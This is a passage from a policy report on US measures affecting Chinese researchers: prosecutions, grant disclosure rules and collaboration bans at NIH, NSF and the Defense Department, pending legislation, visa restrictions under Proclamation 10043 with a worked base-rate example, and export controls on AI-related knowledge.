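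As in the first initiative, prosecutors rely on false-statement charges, present individual researchers as part of a Chinese campaign, and have dropped cases that they announced with great confidence. But the defendants and the charges have changed. The first initiative's best-known defendants were professors with secure jobs, whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese employment to win grants. Most of the people charged at Michigan and Indiana were students or visiting scholars. The largest group of newer cases concerned the smuggling of biological samples, which is easier to prove than a scheme to defraud NASA. The government can also deport temporary visitors. A visiting scholar in jail who can plead guilty and go home has little reason to spend two years fighting the charge, as Hu did, so courts test the government's evidence less often.

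Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, thought the authorities were moving from criminal prosecution towards civil enforcement, which is less visible and, in Zhu's view, more effective. Olsen had recommended civil penalties in 2022 as the milder option for weak cases. They are milder for the person concerned, but they also require less proof, and an agency can usually impose an administrative penalty without a jury.

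Federal prosecutors say they are responding to a real and growing threat. In *DOJ prosecutor says Chinese espionage is 'extremely pervasive' in US* (2026), Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, says his office has charged several alleged Chinese spies in recent months. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.* reports that a Chinese citizen was indicted late in the year for allegedly visiting the United States repeatedly to gather intelligence while posing as a think-tank employee. These defendants are accused of working for the Chinese state, and if the accusations hold up in court, they will be much better evidence of espionage than a mislabelled package of worms.

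Fisher's claim of an increase is hard to test. Fisher is a defence lawyer whose clients are people under investigation, and the government publishes no count of the searches, border stops and interviews that end without charges. The China Initiative, by contrast, had a name and a web page that, though unreliable, let outsiders work out how often prosecutors failed.

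## How research funders police ties to China

Agencies that fund research can act against a scientist without proving a crime, because they set the conditions on their own grants. For years they relied mainly on requiring scientists to disclose foreign jobs and money, then judging whether these were a problem. Congress and the agencies later added bans on working with China or with particular Chinese institutions, most of them since 2025.

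### What applicants have to disclose

An applicant for a federal grant lists current jobs and appointments, often including unpaid ones, and other sources of research support. Agency staff can compare the list with the applicant's publications, where scientists routinely name their employers and thank their funders. If a professor thanks a Chinese foundation in a paper but omits its grant from an application, the agency can ask the university to explain. The university, as the employer, then decides what to do about the professor.

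The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes a guide for officials who review research proposals. Besides papers, the current version mentions CVs, university web pages and social media posts as places where foreign ties may appear (Department of War, 2026). Honorary and visiting positions count as affiliations, but time spent as a student does not.

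The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred scientists who currently participate in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from receiving defence research money. Such a programme offers a scientist money, a title, free travel or something else of value in return for improper acts, such as handing over unpublished data, recruiting colleagues or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The sponsor must also be based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or appear on a Defense Department list. Paid work in China is therefore not automatically malign, although the department names the Thousand Talents Plan and five other programmes as threats.

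Applicants now have to certify more of this in advance. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences, has required new certifications with each proposal since 2 December 2025, according to an NSF notice (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires security training and individual certifications for applications due on or after 25 May 2026, according to Chapman University's *Proposal Preparation Updates From Federal Sponsors*.

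### The NIH investigations

NIH showed how much a funder could do by enforcing disclosure rules alone. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, warned more than 10,000 institutions in a letter that some scientists were hiding foreign support, leaking confidential grant applications they were reviewing, or diverting intellectual property abroad. NIH officials then began writing to individual universities and hospitals about named scientists, describing apparent ties to foreign institutions, mostly Chinese, and asking the employer to investigate.

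NIH generally awards grants to institutions rather than individuals, so an employer that ignored a letter risked its own funding. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston received letters about five scientists, and by April 2019 it had moved to remove three of them.

Science reported in March 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. Few were criminally charged. APA Justice's list of academics and government scientists prosecuted under the China Initiative, which covers every funder, has only 24 names. Even if all 24 had been NIH cases, 79 scientists would have lost their jobs without being charged.

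Some of the conduct was a real problem for funders. A scientist with a full-time contract in China can't also work full-time on an NIH project, and a reviewer who sends a competitor's application abroad breaches confidentiality. Other scientists may have left a visiting title off a form whose requirements NIH did not explain in more detail until July 2019. Most of the letters and findings stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 103 belonged in each group.

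NIH maintained that employers made their own personnel decisions, which was formally true but left the scientists in a weak position. The university could cite pressure from NIH, NIH could cite the university's decision, and no court tested the evidence as courts had in the cases of Anming Hu and Franklin Tao.

### From a ban on China to a list of institutions

The Wolf Amendment of 2011, the NASA spending restriction at the centre of Hu's case, leaves the agency little discretion over individual projects with China. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, put it into a spending law, and Congress has renewed it every year since. NASA can fund bilateral work with China only if it first certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The restriction does not cover projects involving several countries.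 NASA gave such a certification in late 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon.

Wolf's rule covers all of China, but for defence research Congress singled out individual institutions. Section 1286 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2019 told the Defense Department to work with universities on protecting research, and the department now publishes a list of foreign institutions under that section. The latest version appeared in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reports 130 institutions on it, 88 of them in mainland China.

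The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* include many military academies, but also large civilian universities such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China. Ten institutes and centres of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are listed, including the Institute of Computing Technology. The only part of Tsinghua University listed is its Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute, and Peking University does not appear. An American computer scientist might struggle to guess these distinctions, and the department does not publish the evidence behind each entry.

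The list gained legal force in stages. Two associations of research universities, AAU and APLU, trace the funding ban to Section 238 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 215 of the following year's act extended it. The associations disagree with the department about what the ban covers. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes a limit on funding researchers who receive support from a listed institution. The department reads the ban as covering any fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution or its employees, as well as the use of the institution's equipment. The difference is large because many American scientists have worked with someone at Fudan without taking Fudan's money.

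### The Defense Department's 2026 rules

In January 2026 the Department of War introduced measures that went beyond what Congress had required. In *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the department presented them as protection against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. The measures followed an investigation in which a House committee counted about 1,400 papers, published over two years, on which Pentagon-funded researchers had worked with Chinese institutions.

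The department put the measures into effect through its guide for reviewers. *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the 2025 version referred to four restricted-party lists and the 2026 version refers to 13. The 13 include the Section 1286 list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, and lists of Chinese military companies, sanctioned people, telecommunications equipment and firms linked to forced labour. According to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*, the department released the guide on 9 March, with changes taking effect by 8 May.

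The guide attaches different consequences to different ties:

| What the reviewer finds | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The proposal plans joint research with a listed organisation or one of its employees | No funding |
| A key researcher currently takes part in a malign talent programme | No funding |
| A key researcher had a post at a listed organisation in the past five years | Funding only with safeguards |
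| A key researcher published with someone at a listed organisation in the past five years | Funding only with safeguards |
| A key researcher received money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in the past five years | Funding only with safeguards |

Officials choose the safeguards case by case. Under the guide, co-authorship "should not be a basis for rejection", and the ban on collaboration applies to joint work identified in the proposal. A professor who wrote a paper with a colleague in Shanghai in 2024 can therefore still win a defence grant. But the need for safeguards gives the professor and the university a reason to avoid another such paper. An assistant secretary may also waive Congress's ban on work with institutions on the Section 1286 list if a project serves national security.

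In August 2026 the Department of War then ordered 30 universities to audit their existing links with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded language and culture centres. The universities had to report back by 31 August to remain eligible for future federal research money. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said the department had "zero tolerance" for partnerships that endangered national security (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*).

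The audits ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release issued by the Select Committee on the CCP on 19 October. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, called the collaborations "dangerous", but the release does not identify any of them or describe any technology that China obtained through them. The number shows that universities will cut ties quickly when their funding is at stake, but it is poor evidence of how risky the ties were.

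### The National Science Foundation's ban

NSF tried to manage the risk of individual projects until 8 July 2026, when it abandoned that approach in a letter to researchers (NSF 26-022). *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

The letter, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announces two prohibitions. NSF money may not pay for research "in collaboration with restricted entities" or their employees. The senior and key researchers on a grant also may not hold a position at a restricted entity or receive research support from one while the grant lasts. The ban on collaboration applies only to the NSF-funded project, so a professor could still work with a listed university on something else, but the ban on positions and support applies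 whatever the subject.

An appendix to the letter sets out which organisations are restricted. It contains 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. According to UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, they include the Defense Department's Section 1286 list and its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The others come from the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments, the customs service and the Federal Communications Commission.

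The key researchers and an official authorised to sign for the university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The university must also find and deal with any prohibited activity before it spends the money. The law firm Steptoe warns that a knowingly or recklessly false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, the main civil law against defrauding the government. The government would not need a criminal conviction to seek those penalties, and whistleblowers could also raise allegations.

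NSF has not defined "collaboration". The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* told its researchers that the agency seemed to favour a broad reading that might affect co-authorship. Universities also wanted to know whether an open conversation at a conference would count, according to 凤凰网's retelling of a report in Science. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns that if a doctoral student moves to a restricted institution, the former supervisor can't continue an NSF-funded project that the two began at Rochester.

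Universities prepared for the ban to start on 1 October 2026, but it is unclear whether it took effect then. NSF had promised only to introduce it during fiscal 2027, which began that day, together with new general guidance for grant holders. That guidance was still a draft when public comments closed in late August. On 19 October Moolenaar was still urging federal research agencies to follow the Pentagon's lead, which suggests he did not consider the matter settled across the government.

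NSF justified the change by arguing that safeguards on individual projects were "not sufficient" when the government had already judged an organisation to be a risk. It also said that matching the Defense Department's approach would reduce paperwork, which is plausible, since a university with grants from both agencies would otherwise have to apply two standards.

The strongest criticism is that agencies created the lists for other purposes, as 胡 (2026) points out in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary for a Chinese state newspaper. The Section 1260H list keeps companies out of the American military's supply chain, and the communications list keeps certain equipment out of the American market. The Entity List restricts exports, and export rules exempt published fundamental research. UCSF's guidance also notes that the lists rest on different laws, but adds that a funder may use them to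 set its own conditions, so NSF is probably within its powers. Still, a company's place on a list of risky telecommunications equipment is little evidence of how risky it is to write a mathematics paper with one of its employees.

American critics worried more about the harm to science. According to 凤凰网, the Stanford physicist Peter Michelson thought the policy would only harm American science. Denis Simon, a former senior administrator at Duke Kunshan University in China, feared it would let Moolenaar add any institution he liked to those already banned. Moolenaar controls none of the lists, but he presses for additions, and in October he asked the Pentagon to expand the Section 1286 list.

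A new NSF policy would ban collaborations with hundreds of Chinese organisations. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes Science's description of a ban on working with "nearly all Chinese research institutions". That may be too strong, since 凤凰网 reports that some leading institutions are not on the lists. One is Tsinghua, which recently recruited Omar Yaghi, a winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, from the University of California, Berkeley.

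### The White House budget office's proposal

A broader rule would close that gap. On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed to rewrite the general rules for federal grants. 凤凰网 reports that the proposal would bar collaboration with all "foreign entities of concern" and "countries of concern", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American-funded scientists could not then work with Yaghi at Tsinghua. Like the Wolf Amendment, the rule would depend on the country, whatever the institution had done, but it would apply to grants across the government.

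The proposal would also change how such rules take effect. The budget office does not award research grants itself. Its guidance currently binds universities only after each agency adopts it through its own rule-making (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the proposal, agencies would automatically adopt later changes to the regulation. The office could then tighten the terms of research grants at every agency at once, and universities would lose the chance to argue with each agency separately.

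More than 60 higher education associations asked the office to withdraw the plan, according to *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal* (2026) from the American Council on Education (ACE), which represents colleges and universities. Their main objections were that the plan would move grant decisions away from scientific merit and make awards easier to cancel. In August, ACE and 24 other groups asked NSF not to copy parts of the plan into its own guidance while the main rule was unfinished. One of their complaints was that NSF's draft would broaden restrictions on foreign collaboration.

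Congress has paused the rule. A spending law that President Donald Trump signed on 2 September bars the budget office from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026. *More Than a Funding Extension*, an analysis by the accounting firm BDO, stresses that the law does not withdraw the proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, would extend the pause to 19 March 2027.

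### Bills to put the bans into law

Moolenaar's first attempt at a government-wide law was the SAFE Research Act, which the House passed in 2025 as part of its defence policy bill. The act would have denied federal money to researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", according to *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025). They would have remained ineligible for five years after ending the tie, unless they ended it within 90 days of the law's passage. Applicants would also have had to report five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

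Moolenaar argued that joint work strengthened China's military with research that American taxpayers had paid for. AAU and APLU replied that the bill's definitions were so broad that universities would have to cut off many foreign partners. They preferred the Defense Department's existing practice of judging each project separately, partly because joint work can show Americans where China is ahead. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which represents Asian American researchers, feared biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill would penalise teaching relationships that the CHIPS Act had deliberately exempted.

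Negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that they also dropped a Senate provision that would have stopped universities with defence research money from signing contracts with certain foreign organisations. They removed a House provision that would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with such organisations for three years, but kept the one-year extension of the Section 1286 funding ban.

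Within weeks the Defense Department had adopted much of what Congress had declined to pass. Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then tried to extend that approach to every agency by introducing the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, or SIRA Act, on 14 May 2026. The bill would forbid using federal research awards to collaborate with any organisation on a long series of government lists, or with an individual "associated with" such an organisation.

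The SAFE Research Act would have made researchers ineligible because of their affiliations. The new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), restricts what they may do with an award, which is less drastic for the individual. But it defines collaboration very broadly, covering co-authorship, data sharing, visiting appointments and joint supervision of students, as long as the activity is part of a federally funded award. Agency heads could add other arrangements.

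In *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on China, Moolenaar said the bill "turns their executive actions into law", referring to the administration and the Defense Department. The bill would go further than the department's guide on co-authorship. A past paper with someone at a listed university calls for safeguards under the guide, but the bill would make it illegal to write such a paper as part of a federal award without a waiver. Banks argued that the Chinese Communist Party should not receive "a single dime" of American research funding, even indirectly. But co-authors do not necessarily pay each other, so the case for banning joint papers has to rest on the knowledge they exchange.

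An agency head could waive the ban for national security reasons, or for a collaboration essential to a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose that could not reasonably be achieved otherwise. A joint test of dangerous AI systems might qualify. The agency would have to notify Congress within 30 days, naming the recipient and giving its reasons, and few officials would want to defend a Chinese partnership to Moolenaar's committee.

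The defence bill for fiscal 2027 was still pending in early December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The bill is an obvious place for the SIRA Act, since Moolenaar used the previous year's bill in the same way, but it is uncertain whether the final text will include the act. Congress also has to decide whether to renew the Section 1286 funding ban, which it extended for only one year. If the ban lapsed, the Defense Department could keep its broader prohibition, which rests on the department's January memorandum as well as on the law.

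## Visa bans and revocations for Chinese students and researchers

Funding rules do little to stop a Chinese student who pays tuition or a visiting scholar whose salary comes from China. The government can keep them out by refusing them visas, without accusing them of anything. The main such rule is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020 and the Biden administration continued to enforce.

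### What Proclamation 10043 bars

US law lets the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" whose arrival he finds detrimental to the national interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Suspend Entry of Aliens Under 8 U.S.C. § 1182(f)* (2024) explains. The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) uses that power to bar some Chinese nationals from entering to study or do research on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including many visiting scholars). It does not apply to anyone coming for undergraduate study.

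The ban covers people who currently receive money from a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion policy, or who have ever worked, studied or done research at one. A bachelor's degree from a covered university therefore counts against its holder for life. The proclamation's preamble justifies the ban by citing students who have been associated with the Chinese military, but the ban also covers people who only attended a civilian university that supports the policy.

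The exemptions cover green-card holders, spouses of US citizens or green-card holders, members of the US armed forces and their immediate families, and people whom the United States must admit under international agreements. Officials can also admit someone for law-enforcement reasons or in the national interest.

The exemption that could matter most is for people in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. According to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's website, the secretaries of state and homeland security have decided which fields qualify but have not published their decision. A State Department fact sheet did name some fields that are not exempt, including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and aerospace.

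The list of covered institutions is also secret. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that the government keeps it secret to stop Beijing from getting around the rule by sending people from universities that aren't covered.

Researchers have identified 11 civilian universities as the most likely targets of the visa restrictions, all of them on the Commerce Department's public Entity List. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which China's industry ministry supervises and which have long-standing links to the arms industry. Graduates of these universities can guess that they will probably be refused a visa. The secrecy about who is covered is harder on applicants from universities where only a few laboratories do military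 work, because they cannot find out whether the restrictions apply to them.

### One applicant at the consulate

Suppose a graduate of Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, wins a place on an American doctoral programme in machine learning. She applies for an F visa and has an interview at a consulate. Since June 2025, the officer must also review her online presence, partly to look for hostility towards the United States, according to a State Department cable described in *Action Request* (2025), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA).

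A visa officer asks a Chinese applicant where she has studied and what she plans to research. If she answers Harbin Institute of Technology and machine learning, the interview may end once the officer decides that Presidential Proclamation 10043 covers the institute and does not exempt the field. KTVZ's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students could be hurting*, a 2021 CNN report, includes an applicant who recalls that the officer stopped asking questions, typed for a minute or two and handed over a slip stamped "PP10043". China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* quotes a handwritten note on another refusal that gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in such stories, but the note fits the text of the proclamation.

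A separate security check applies to sensitive fields. Immigration law bars anyone an officer has reason to believe is coming to break export-control law. To spot such cases, officers use a Technology Alert List of sensitive fields. Temple University's *Technology Alert List* reproduces an instruction to refer suspicious applicants even if their field is not listed. The current list is not public, according to a law firm's analysis, Visaserve's *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump’s “Extreme Vetting”*.

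In these cases the officer asks Washington for a security advisory opinion, code-named Visas Mantis. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 9* (2012) says that this keeps decisions consistent and lets other agencies comment. Passing the security check would not help the applicant if the proclamation applied, because the check concerns what she might do in the United States and the proclamation concerns where she has been.

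During the check, her application shows as "refused", although the case is still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) calls this stage administrative processing. The lawyer behind Law and Border says waits have sometimes exceeded a year and one client waited eight years. Even a wait of a few months can make a student miss the start of a course.

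A visa applicant who receives a final refusal can apply again but generally cannot challenge the decision in court. She has a better chance of suing over a long delay, because most courts that have considered the question do not treat administrative processing as a final decision.

### Refusals and revocations by year

The State Department published separate figures for the proclamation only at first.

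| Fiscal year (October to September) | Refusals recorded under Proclamation 10043 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 |
| 2021 | 1,964 |
| 2022 | no more than 1,764 |
| 2023 | no more than 1,209 |
| 2024 | no more than 1,102 |

The 2020 figure, from the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, covers only the ban's first four months, when the pandemic had closed most consular services. Student visa processing in China did not resume until May 2021, according to Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US for Small Number of Graduate*, so most of the 1,964 refusals in fiscal 2021 probably came in about five months, among applicants who had been waiting since the previous year. Only 47 people overcame a refusal that year, according to The PIE News, an education news site.

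From 2022 the State Department dropped the separate line, so the later figures in the table are the totals for temporary visas refused to people of any nationality under presidential entry bans. Those totals appear to include refusals of Chinese students, so they are an upper limit, and the real numbers could be much lower.

Temporary-visa refusals based on individual suspicion of espionage, sabotage or illegal technology transfer also fell, from 586 in fiscal 2020 to 136 in fiscal 2024, according to State Department figures for all nationalities. Officers may be using the proclamation in cases where they once had to show reason to suspect the individual, but the figures cannot confirm this because they cover every country.

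VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, puts the 2021 refusals at about 2% of the visas issued to Chinese students. That understates the ban's reach, because many student visas go to undergraduates, who are exempt. Zwetsloot and colleagues used Chinese universities' employment reports to estimate that 2,847 graduates of the 11 listed universities went straight to further study in the United States in 2019. After adjusting for people the reports missed, such as graduates who had worked for a few years first, they estimated that the ban blocks 3,000 to 5,000 students each year. That would be 16% to 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) each year.

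The authors have low confidence in this estimate, which assumes that the secret list resembles the Entity List and that all STEM fields are covered. It is higher than the official refusal counts partly because it includes people who expect a refusal and so never apply. The authors think these people may be the majority.

The data on revocations are worse. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation in the proclamation's first few months, but has not published an annual series since. The total of more than 100,000 revocations in 2025, up from about 40,000 in 2024, covers all nationalities and reasons. According to The American Bazaar, officials said most of those visas belonged to business travellers and tourists who had overstayed.

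### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical" fields, and would screen future applicants from China and Hong Kong more closely. Rubio did not specify these fields in the announcement (FDD, 2025). If the government counted all 18 technologies on its list of critical ones, the policy could affect more than 100,000 students, over a third of those from China and Hong Kong, according to *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work*, an article from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

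In August 2025, President Trump said that the country would take 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number enrolled, but he did not repeal Proclamation 10043. The May announcement may still have put people off. The Daily Herald's *Under Trump, legal immigration to U.S. is falling from most countries* reports that the government issued 11% fewer visas, excluding tourist visas, in the first eight months of 2025 than a year earlier, with the largest falls for India and China. The State Department had also paused student visa interviews that spring, so the announcement cannot account for the whole decline.

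A Homeland Security rule released on 16 July 2026 will probably affect more people. Students and exchange visitors could previously stay for as long as their course or programme lasted. The rule limits most of them to four years, after which they must apply for an extension (The News International, *Trump tightens visa rules for students, exchange visitors and foreign journalists*, 2026). It applies to all nationalities but sets a 90-day limit specifically for Chinese journalists. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the administration presented the changes as a way to combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, and that legal experts condemned them. Beijing hinted at retaliation (Chen, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, 2026).

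Because an American doctorate usually takes five or six years, most doctoral students will need the government's permission to continue partway through, when they know far more about a laboratory's unpublished work than they did on arrival. Officials who worry about technology transfer may see that timing as an advantage, but the requirement also creates a new risk that supervisors will lose students in the middle of a project.

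Proclamation 10043 does not mention H-1B visas for skilled workers, so a Harbin graduate who could not enter as a visiting scholar might still be able to join an American technology company. This gap is odd in the case of AI, because companies do most of the leading work. Since December 2025, H-1B applicants have had to make their social media profiles public. Proclamation 10973, of September 2025, required employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B workers coming from abroad, whatever their nationality. The White House issued a further proclamation on the same subject, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), on 18 September, days before the earlier one was due to expire.

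### Should officers screen by institution?

A consular officer has a few minutes with each applicant, which is enough to check the applicant's university but not their intentions. Prosecutors usually act only after the technology has been transferred. Before 2020, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues, the State Department argued that it lacked the legal power to refuse visas to Chinese students and researchers it considered potential risks.

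The best argument for the ban is that many Seven Sons graduates go on to work for state arms companies or the military, and they can lawfully take what they learned in America with them, without any spying. If the aim is to prevent that, a degree from a university closely tied to the arms industry is relevant evidence.

Critics object that officials can learn little about an individual from the university they attended. Under the proclamation, officials need no evidence that an applicant has done or plans anything wrong. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, called the criteria "overly broad" for this reason, according to The PIE News (2021). The Seven Sons are also elite universities, and nobody knows how much their students consider military links when they enrol.

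The ban can also miss dangerous people, since some laboratories at unlisted universities do military work. According to a State Department paper quoted by Law and Border, more than 150 Chinese universities have held credentials for classified weapons research. Law and Border counts Tsinghua and Peking among them, so extending the ban to all of them would close the gap but exclude many of China's best young scientists.

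*The Immigration Suspension Impacting Chinese International Students* (2020), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argued that the ban might be redundant because export controls and Visas Mantis already addressed the risk. That holds for illegal transfers, but neither measure is designed to stop a student from lawfully learning published science. For illegal transfers, individual checks seem able to find things a list would miss. The lawyer behind Law and Border, who opposes the proclamation, has seen security checks catch scientists who used cover affiliations to hide ties to the Chinese military.

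### A base-rate example

The share of refused applicants who would be collectors, meaning people who come to gather technology for the Chinese state, depends heavily on how rare collectors are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply and 1 in 1,000 is a collector. The screen catches 80% of collectors and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Collectors | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
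| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Refused | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Admitted | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |

Of the 5,075 people refused, 80 are collectors, or about 1.6%. The screen turns away roughly 62 other people for each collector it stops, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes when almost everyone screened is innocent.

Catching every collector would raise the share of collectors among refused applicants only from 1.6% to 2%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 7%. If 1 applicant in 100 were a collector, the share would be about 14%. But Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that the proclamation blocks 9% to 15% of all new Chinese graduate students, and if the screen wrongly flagged 10% of innocent applicants, the share would fall to 0.8%. China could lower it further by sending collectors with no link to a listed university.

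The share would probably be much higher if the aim were to keep out future arms engineers, who are surely more common than spies among graduates of the Seven Sons. The ban is therefore harder to defend as a measure against spying than as a limit on military training.

Officers could also investigate applicants from listed universities instead of automatically refusing them. Suppose a second, independent check confirmed 80% of the flagged collectors and cleared 95% of the other flagged applicants. The government would then refuse about 314 people instead of 5,075, and about 20% of those refused would be collectors. It would also admit 36 collectors instead of 20, and thousands of applicants would wait for the second check.

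## Export controls on AI knowledge

Visa rules determine which Chinese researchers may enter an American laboratory, and export controls limit what people working there may share with them or with colleagues in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets those limits in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations mainly cover goods such as chips and machine tools, but they also cover knowledge. They do not apply to published research, and since November 2026 they have had no entry for AI model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model.

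### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

The statute defines "technology" as information, tangible or intangible, needed to develop, produce or use a product, software or another technology, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown. A chip design or detailed instructions for training a model could qualify, but a lecture on statistics is very unlikely to.

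Whether technology needs a licence depends on the Commerce Control List, which sets out controlled items and the countries each control applies to. Most technology entries cover only information "required" for a listed item, which section 772.1 of the regulations limits to the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Technology that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and can go to most recipients in China without a licence. Most ordinary AI code and know-how seems to fall into this category.

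The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, as well as sending something out of the country. The law treats such a release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, explains that a release can be a conversation, a written exchange or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. Under this rule, a professor in Ohio who explains a controlled process to a Chinese student is exporting it to China.

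The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists US citizens, green-card holders and people with protected status, such as refugees, as exempt. To share information with anyone else, the laboratory needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to that person's home country.

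### Published work and fundamental research

Section 734.7 excludes published information from the regulations. Information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the exclusion also covers a manuscript meant for publication when it is sent to American or foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

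Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research, provided that the researchers intend to publish them and haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The regulations follow NSDD-189, the Reagan-era directive, in treating fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish. Unlike the directive, the exclusion doesn't depend on federal funding, so a company's research can qualify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a paper that every journal rejects still counts if its authors meant to publish it.

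A laboratory can lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions meant as precautions. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, the policy of Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, denies the exclusion to projects whose sponsor must approve publication or for which the laboratory has accepted limits on team members' citizenship. A university that agrees to keep Chinese nationals off a project as a precaution might bring the project under the export rules, and would then have to check every foreign member of the team. The same could happen if a funder demands a right to approve papers with foreign co-authors, as parts of the National Institutes of Health reportedly did in 2026.

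The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, controlled technology released to researchers for their work stays controlled. This matters in AI because a company's safety team may study a secret model and then publish a paper about it. The paper can be shared freely, but the code and weights behind it are not part of the published result. If the company later decides not to publish some findings, the exclusion stops covering them.

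### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, to the Entity List in January 2025. It said Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation, which the company denied. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, as part of a group of organisations it accused of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's military industry.

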